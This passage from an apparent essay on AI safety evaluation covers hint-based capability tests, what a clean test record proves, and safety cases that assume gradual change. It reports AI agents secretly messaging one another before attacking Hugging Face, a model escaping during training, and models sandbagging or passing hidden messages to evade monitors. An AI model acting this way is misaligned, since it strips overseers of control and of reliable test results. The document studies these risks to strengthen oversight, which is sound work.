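Unlearning can leave traces of an idea, which would make the unaided success rate too high. It can also damage other skills. After researchers made Gemma-4-12B, the largest of the three models, forget the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, its score on a mathematics exam fell from 82% to 46%, so some of its failures may have been unrelated to the missing idea. Scores for most of the other unlearned models fell much less.

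In a separate experiment, the researchers left the models' knowledge intact but prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. Average success across four models fell by 23 percentage points. Models can therefore depend on a cue to recall something they know, and a hint may work by reminding them of it. This matters mainly for estimating how likely a model is to succeed without the hint, because many ordinary prompts might contain the same cue. It makes little difference to how dangerous the model is with the hint.

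### Ideas for faster training

Results on research tasks are less clear-cut. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which successive records had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of 19 tasks, an AI agent started from one record and tried to match the next. If the old record was ten minutes and the new one eight, an agent that reached nine would have recovered 50% of the improvement.

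Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The hints described the actual change behind the next record as pseudocode (an outline of the program), a short text or a miniature paper. With pseudocode, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40%. Its best result was 46%, with all three hints together. Pseudocode is nearly a full plan, so the agent mostly still lacked the skill to carry it out. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do much better, but the comparison shows how a ladder of hints can rule out a missing idea as the only obstacle.

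DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. The researchers suggest that it tried to make the complicated changes the hint described and produced faulty code, whereas without a hint it often left the program unchanged. A tester who saw only the runs with a hint would have underestimated the model.

### When hints mislead

Hints can also hurt in mathematics. *HintMR* (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 75 problems. The model solved 35 without hints and 59 with hints from a large model, but only 27 with the least helpful hints tested. *MathAdv* (2026) gave models hints in ordinary language while they wrote formal proofs for a computer to check. The hints tended to help general-purpose models, but could interfere with models specialised in formal proof. Failure on the key-idea rung may therefore mean that the testers explained the idea badly, or in a form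 that does not suit the model.

More help does not always make a model more likely to succeed. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model progressively longer parts of worked solutions. On 68% to 75% of the problems, success did not rise steadily, and a model that succeeded with one portion could fail with a longer one. The most important steps tended to come early, and later material could be distracting. Testers should therefore try every level of help, even after the model fails at one, and try several wordings of the key idea.

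These tests also need repeated runs, because chance can look like the effect of a hint. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) removed the puzzle-setters' own hints from 40 puzzles. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by 10.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15. Another 215 puzzles had no hints to remove, so the models saw the same text twice. Their overall scores on these changed by at most 1.4 points, but between 9 and 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right. The average effect of the hints is therefore fairly convincing, but a single pair of runs on one puzzle would show little, and the same applies to a test of one dangerous task.

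### Testing whether a model can find the idea

The supplied-idea test measures how well a model uses an idea, and a companion test measures how often it finds one. In the companion test, testers ask the model to list many candidate ideas, without carrying any out, and count how often the right one appears. Listing ideas takes far less time than a full attempt, so testers can run many more trials.

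Suppose the key idea appears in 3 of 1,000 lists, and the model carries it out 60% of the time when given the idea. If the model always pursued the key idea after listing it, its unaided success rate would be about 0.18%. But if each list contained 50 ideas and the model picked one at random, the rate would be 50 times lower. Testers should therefore also ask the model to choose from its own list.

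In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven leading models could work out a published paper's idea from the earlier works it cited. Each model saw those works but not the paper, and gave five hypotheses about what the paper had proposed. Another model judged whether each hypothesis matched the real idea. Across 643 papers in six fields, 13.3% of the best model's hypotheses matched. In a separate count, which used the best model in each field and a smaller panel of judges, about 55% of papers had at least one matching hypothesis.

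The researchers also had four models review one another's ideas and hold a tournament to select the best five. The share of matching hypotheses rose to 36%, but the share of papers with at least one match rose only to 57%. Like feedback in the algorithm experiment, the reviews and tournament mostly improved results on problems where the models already had the right idea.

These figures probably overstate how often models would find such ideas unprompted. Each paper's references were chosen with its idea in mind, so the reading list is a hint about where to look. Chen and colleagues have also not reported how often human experts agree with the judging models about what counts as a match.

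A model might also remember a paper from its training. Testers can reduce this risk by using results published after the model's training data ends. On the 236 papers published after all seven models' training data ended, the best single model in each field still matched about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 15% for the full set. Other studies disagree about how much memory helps. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) found no consistent advantage on older findings after accounting for difficulty, but *InquiTree* (2026) found that all but one of its models did worse on papers published after their training data ended. Newer papers may simply be harder, but using them is still safer because testers then don't have to determine how much memory helps.

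*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to ignore what it has learned about the time after a given date does not reliably work. A cleaner method is to train a model only on old text. Talkie, for example, is a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1930. Testers could ask it for later ideas and be fairly sure that it had not read them. But it would also lack the facts behind many of those ideas. It could hardly rediscover Szilard's 1933 idea of a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on neutrons, because physicists did not discover the neutron until 1932. Talkie is also far smaller than the models that developers worry about.

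### Objections to the method

Testers can supply only the ideas they know, so they cannot write a hint for an attack or a weapon that nobody has thought of. They can instead supply many recently discovered ideas from the same field. If a model carries out 45 of 50, the developer should assume that it could probably carry out the next one too. This is a guess, because the known ideas are ones that people managed to put into practice, and an undiscovered idea may be harder to use. But making this assumption is better than treating the model as safe because it has not found the idea itself.

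A hint may also give away the answer along with the idea. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 17.5% of problems from a mathematics competition without a hint and 47.9% when the prompt suggested the correct final answer. It mentioned the hint in only about 4% of its responses, so testers cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to detect when a hint has given away the answer.

A less obvious case comes from security. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes tests of whether several other models could find a software flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. None found it when given the whole file, and none identified it reliably when given only the function that contained it. Models succeeded reliably only when given a precise description of how the flaw worked. That description spared them from having to locate and recognise the flaw themselves, which may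 be the hard part.

To limit how much of the solution a hint gives away, testers can write the shortest hint that names the missing idea. They can also give that hint to a much weaker model. If the weak model succeeds too, either the hint contains most of the solution or the remaining work is easy, and people who know the field can usually tell which. Testers can also try a hint of similar length about an unrelated idea, because any improvement it causes must come from something other than the missing idea.

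Even a very short hint may be valuable. One mathematician quoted in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) considers how few hints an expert would have needed to reach the disproof that an OpenAI model found in May 2026. The first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which gives about one bit of information because the only alternative is to look for a proof. The mathematician had thought a little about the problem but never tried to disprove the conjecture, because they believed it was probably true. Testers who ask a model to "disprove" something may therefore have given it a large part of the answer on the rung that is supposed to include no help.

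Writing the idea down can be dangerous. A document that explains the missing step in a weapon would be worth stealing, and if it ended up in training data, the next model would have the idea from the start. Testers should use stand-ins for the most dangerous tasks. When they need the real idea, they can keep the hints and the model's answers on an isolated system and publish only the success rates. Even then, outsiders would learn from a rise from 0% to 60% that a usable idea exists.

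Results from a stand-in may not carry over to the real task. In the algorithm experiment, all 20 tasks were short programming problems with known solutions, yet Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate with a full explanation ranged from 5% to 100%. Someone who had used the majority problem as a stand-in for the route problem would have overestimated the model's success rate twentyfold. Testing several stand-ins gives a range of success rates, and a cautious developer would plan for the highest.

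### Using a stronger model's ideas

When a new model makes a discovery, testers can give the idea to older models and see whether they can use it. This provides testers with an idea they lacked, but only after a model has found it. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models with public weights "recovered much of the same analysis" when tested on flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The researchers had given these models the right code and context, so the result shows that the models could recognise the flaws but not that they could have found them.

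Semgrep's failures with the whole file suggest that the obstacle was finding the flaw, but a later post disputes this. AISLE's *System Over Model* claims that a simple system built on cheap models found real flaws by running many parallel searches across an entire codebase, without being told where to look. If that is right, the earlier models had a low but nonzero chance of finding a flaw, and enough attempts made up for it. The two companies ran different tests, so both results may be correct.

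A similar test in mathematics went further. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the unit distance conjecture without internet access. The model had been released three months before OpenAI disproved the conjecture. Many agents ran over 15 rounds and passed partial results and failed attempts on to the next round. They arrived at the central approach of OpenAI's solution and produced a 22-page draft. So an older model could reach the idea with enough organised effort. However, this is one reported success, with no figure for how often such runs fail, and the people who set it up already knew that the conjecture was false.

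Developers could use the same approach on older models to check whether supplied-idea tests would have given early warning. Suppose a new model solves a task that its predecessors never solved, and the developer gives the key idea to the three previous generations. If they carry it out 5%, 25% and 70% of the time, the ability to use the idea was growing steadily, and a supplied-idea test would have revealed it three generations earlier, if anyone had known what to supply. If they carry it out 0%, 0% and 2% of the time, the new model gained both the idea and most of the skill at once, and the test would have given almost no warning.

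Developers can also use the test before releasing a new model. If the new model produces a dangerous idea during internal testing, they can check whether models already in use can carry it out. They can then tighten the safeguards on those models before the idea spreads, although nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public.

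## What a clean record supports for each kind of behaviour

A *clean record* is a set of tests in which the behaviour never occurred. Developers often have little other evidence when they decide whether to build or release the next model. How much a clean record should reassure them depends on whether the tests would have shown any sign if the behaviour were close to appearing.

Suppose 1,000 developers each face a 10% chance that their next model will have a certain dangerous behaviour, and for 100 of them it does. If a precursor has an 80% chance of showing in the current model, 80 of those 100 developers get a warning and 20 get a clean record. The 900 developers whose next model will not have the behaviour also get clean records. So 20 of the 920 clean records, or about 2%, come before a dangerous model. If a precursor has only a 10% chance of showing, the figure is 90 of 990, or about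 9%, which is barely lower than the 10% chance before testing.

This is an application of Bayes's rule. If *r* is the starting probability and *d* is the chance that a precursor would have shown, the probability after a clean record is

*r*(1 − *d*) / (*r*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *r*).

The formula assumes that the sign never appears before a harmless model. If it appears before 40% of harmless models, a clean record is weaker evidence, and the 2% becomes 3.6%.

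Some safety arguments aim for a probability much lower than 2%. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example argument for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants to use an AI coding agent. The argument's top claim is that the agent, including any updates over the next three months, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm in that time. If the dangerous behaviour always led to such harm, a clean record could lower a starting estimate of 10% to that level only if *d* were 99.91%. A developer could hardly justify such a high figure and would need other evidence.

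### How likely a precursor was to show

A test reveals a precursor only if the behaviour has a weak form that the test can register, the model produces it during the trials and the testers recognise it. Suppose the chances of these are 70%, 95% and 90%. Then *d* is about 60%, and a clean record lowers the 10% estimate to 4.3%. Running enough extra trials to raise the 95% to practically 100% would lower the estimate only to 3.9%. Good evidence that the behaviour has a weak form, enough to raise the 70% to 85%, would instead lower it to 2.9%. If the 70% stayed the same, even unlimited trials and perfect testers could not lower the estimate below 3.2%.

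Recognition can fail too. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages for two months before they attacked Hugging Face, but nobody was looking for such messages. Small tests also lower *d*. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the field's weak instruments, which include evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployment.

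Developers could estimate *d* from failures they have already found in their own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. A developer could list such cases and check whether tests of earlier models had shown weak forms of them. If tests had shown weak forms in six of ten cases, the best estimate of *d* would be 60%, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 26% to 88%. A clean record would then leave a risk of between 1% and 8%. The list would also omit failures that nobody has discovered yet, which are probably the ones with the least visible precursors.

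### The four kinds compared

The value of *d* for ordinary tests differs greatly across the four kinds of behaviour. These tests can work well for long tasks if testers score the intermediate stages. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished AISI's 32-step range, but it completed 16 steps on average, so its record would have looked clean only if testers had ignored the intermediate steps.

In the earlier coordination example, copies join once enough others have, and the average threshold falls from 40% to 20% in one generation. Nearly all of the next model's copies would join, yet 100 trials with isolated copies of the current model would have only about a 4% chance of showing anything. A clean record would lower the 10% estimate to 9.6%. Pairs of agents without a shared convention score no better than guessing, however skilled they are, so their failures leave the estimate at 10%. The estimate also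 stays at 10% after 100 failures at a task that requires an idea the model finds once in 100,000 attempts.

| Behaviour | What testers can measure now | What could complete it | How fast that could change | Test that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeed only as a whole | Milestones passed | Success at the hardest step, or recovery from mistakes | From one model to the next, or when someone adds a tool | Milestone tests that allow retries and other routes |
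| Coordination among many copies | How often a copy joins when it believes others have | A first mover, a shared channel or more copies | Within hours | Recorded message boards and live groups |
| Hidden messages | How well models write and read a code that testers supply | A shared convention | Within minutes if someone explains one, or slowly during joint training | Supplied codes, with sender and receiver scored separately |
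| Capabilities that hinge on one idea | How often the model succeeds when given the idea | The idea | Within a day once someone publishes it | Supplied-idea tests on each generation |

For the last three kinds, the missing factor can arrive without a new model, so an accurate test result can go out of date within a week.

The tests in the last column have much higher values of *d*, but they often don't produce clean results with capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, could read 57 of 72 hidden messages once testers explained the code. After a result like that, the developer no longer has a clean record to interpret and has to judge how soon the model might get the one thing it lacks.

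### What can stand in for a precursor

A behaviour cannot succeed more often than a skill it requires. If a model fails all 3,000 trials of the skill, it probably succeeds at the skill less than 0.1% of the time, and the same limit applies to any route that requires it. This is why it is useful to test what Apollo Research calls "but for" skills. The method works even if the full behaviour would appear suddenly, as long as the skill improves gradually.

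The weak point is the assumption that the behaviour requires the ability the model lacks. A model may find another route, as Højmark and colleagues' models did, or get the missing part from a person or another model. Ideas are easy to pass on, so a model's inability to carry out an idea is a more reliable limit than its inability to think of it. But developers want their models to be good at most useful skills, such as programming, so limits on those skills will not last.

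A ceiling can also be outside the model, as when a developer limits how many copies run or stops them from reaching one another or the internet. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research. On 20 September 2026, a model in training still got limited internet access through a misconfigured part of the network.

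**A safety margin.** A developer can act well before a behaviour reaches the danger level, with a margin based on how much one model usually improves on the last. Suppose a behaviour becomes dangerous when it succeeds half the time. If the largest step the developer expects is a 4-fold rise in the odds, it should act when a model succeeds 20% of the time. If it expects a 40-fold rise, it should act at 2.4%. Testers need only 14 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at a 20% rate, but about 120 at 2.4%. A wide margin also means putting costly safeguards on many models that would have been harmless.

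Margins work only for things that testers can measure on a scale that captures whatever might change. Perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI has proposed for industry-wide limits, misses some of these changes. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures also would not change if a company ran ten times as many copies of a model, or if someone gave the model an idea it lacked.

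Testers can create another kind of margin by weakening the safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving red teams full knowledge of a system's defences, or loosening the defences, to make up for attackers who would put in more effort than the red teams do. If today's model cannot beat the weakened safeguards, the full safeguards have some margin against it. But this tests only the attacks that today's model can attempt, and a stronger model might attack differently.

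**Testing intermediate checkpoints** divides one large step between models into several small ones. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend using checkpoints from training runs to attack the company's own isolated environments and find gaps before a stronger version does. The guidelines require a safety analysis first, because a checkpoint strong enough to be informative may also be strong enough to escape.

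A developer can also train at a smaller scale first. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller ones to study how models behaved. Both methods take time, since testers must work hard to bring out each version's abilities. Neither would detect a model that misbehaves only when it has a good chance of success, or a change that comes after training.

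OpenAI releases its models in stages, moving them from research to use by its own staff and then to outside customers, with a safety review before each stage. Few people were using the long-running model when staff use revealed failures. The company then paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, added monitoring and restored limited access.

Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs once in 100,000 uses, and a model goes through stages of 10,000, 100,000 and a million uses. The developer has a 67% chance of seeing the behaviour before the last stage. If the model had gone straight to a million uses, it would have produced about ten cases on average.

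Releasing in stages works less well if the harm depends on how many copies take part. In the earlier example, where each copy joins 1% of the time and the harm takes 300 copies, a stage with 10,000 copies would pass without harm and one with 100,000 would not. The developer would get a clear warning from the earlier stage if it counted the copies taking part, about 100, but no warning if it watched only for the harm. Staged release also cannot prevent the first serious case, and it delays revenue while competitors may be moving faster.

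**Observation after release.** Monitoring can find behaviour that no test included, but it has to be fast. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Its teams should then pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that, in research work, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay therefore comes from deciding whether to give the order.

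Responding within an hour would have been quick enough to interrupt the agents' message board in July, which took three hours to reach 53 participants, but it would be much too slow for harm that a model completes in minutes. Stopping also interrupts development. After the September escape, OpenAI went 11 days without training or evaluating its most capable models.

### How safety cases treat gradualness

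A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. The simplest kind for AI is the argument from inability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which a developer shows that a model has not crossed any of several capability red lines. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper does not claim that such a case would be sound.

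Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out a fuller version for cyberattacks. The developer would proceed as follows:

1. Describe ways in which the model could cause harm, such as helping someone without technical skills to attack critical infrastructure.
2. Choose test tasks that require similar skills, and set a score that the model must stay below.
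3. Run the tests, with and without people helping the model.
4. Show that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

The template relies in at least two places on dangerous abilities appearing gradually. One is the requirement that developers test at least the "easiest" forms of attack, on the reasoning that a model that fails at those is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. This is sensible if models acquire skills in roughly the order people do. But a model with one unusual idea might break a strong system while failing at routine attacks, and 1,000 cooperating copies of a mediocre model do not fit anywhere on a scale based on human attackers.

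Goemans and colleagues also discuss sandbagging, in which a model hides its skills from testers. They argue that a model could not do this to testers who fine-tune it unless its abilities had jumped suddenly, and that the trend across a family of models offers some evidence against such jumps. A smooth trend is good evidence about the quantity that testers measured, but it provides little evidence about a behaviour whose score stays at zero until the behaviour is complete.

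Goemans and colleagues consider attacks that nobody can foresee. Because developers cannot test for these, their safety case template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. They name two ways this could fail. The harm could happen faster than anyone can respond, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The Hugging Face attack suggests a third, because it happened during the company's own tests, and monitoring that begins at release would have missed it.

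Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, state the assumption openly. They rely on "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not jump far when computing power and research effort rise gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time. They concede that if AI went from chatbots to replacing all human work in a single step, a major unforeseen problem would very probably follow. However, one particular behaviour can go from absent to complete while general ability rises smoothly, so the assumption does not cover the four kinds of behaviour.

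*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how an inability argument may stop being valid without anyone noticing. Developers keep retraining AI systems and connecting them to new tools, and people discover new abilities after release. By contrast, engineers freeze aircraft software after certification, so the argument for its safety stays valid until the next design change.

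In its September 2026 statement, OpenAI says it wants structured safety documentation earlier, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines do not cover deployment, so they do not address the effects of users bringing new ideas or a company running more copies of a model.

Several of OpenAI's measures could help against a danger that nobody predicted. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case must look for holes in it and write a dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. The monitoring requirement is narrower, since the systems only have to reliably catch *known* types of misbehaviour.

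In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a big improvement but worries that they rely on listing risks. thezvi also wants an attempt to count as an incident even if safeguards stop it or the model abandons it. This would raise *d* with little effort. If a model fails 99 times for each time it succeeds, counting attempts gives the developer 100 times as many warnings as counting only successes, although it would not help with a model that waits before attempting anything.

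The proposal by Goemans and colleagues deals most directly with behaviours that lack precursors, and it does so without trying to predict them. OpenAI's guidelines deal with them indirectly, through isolation and the power to stop. Safety cases could go further by including an estimate of *d* for each behaviour, with the evidence for it. Goemans and colleagues already suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in their template, which are currently treated as either true or false.

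Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that this kind of argument can hold back a dangerous model. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers will rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, which is risky even if the driver can see the edge.

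Estimates of *d* would be judgements too, and companies would be tempted to choose high ones. But outsiders could dispute a published figure or check it against past failures. Westover's objection is strongest once a supplied-idea test shows that a model can do everything except think of the idea. The developer can then no longer argue that the model is safe because it is incapable, and has to show that its safeguards would work when someone supplies the idea.
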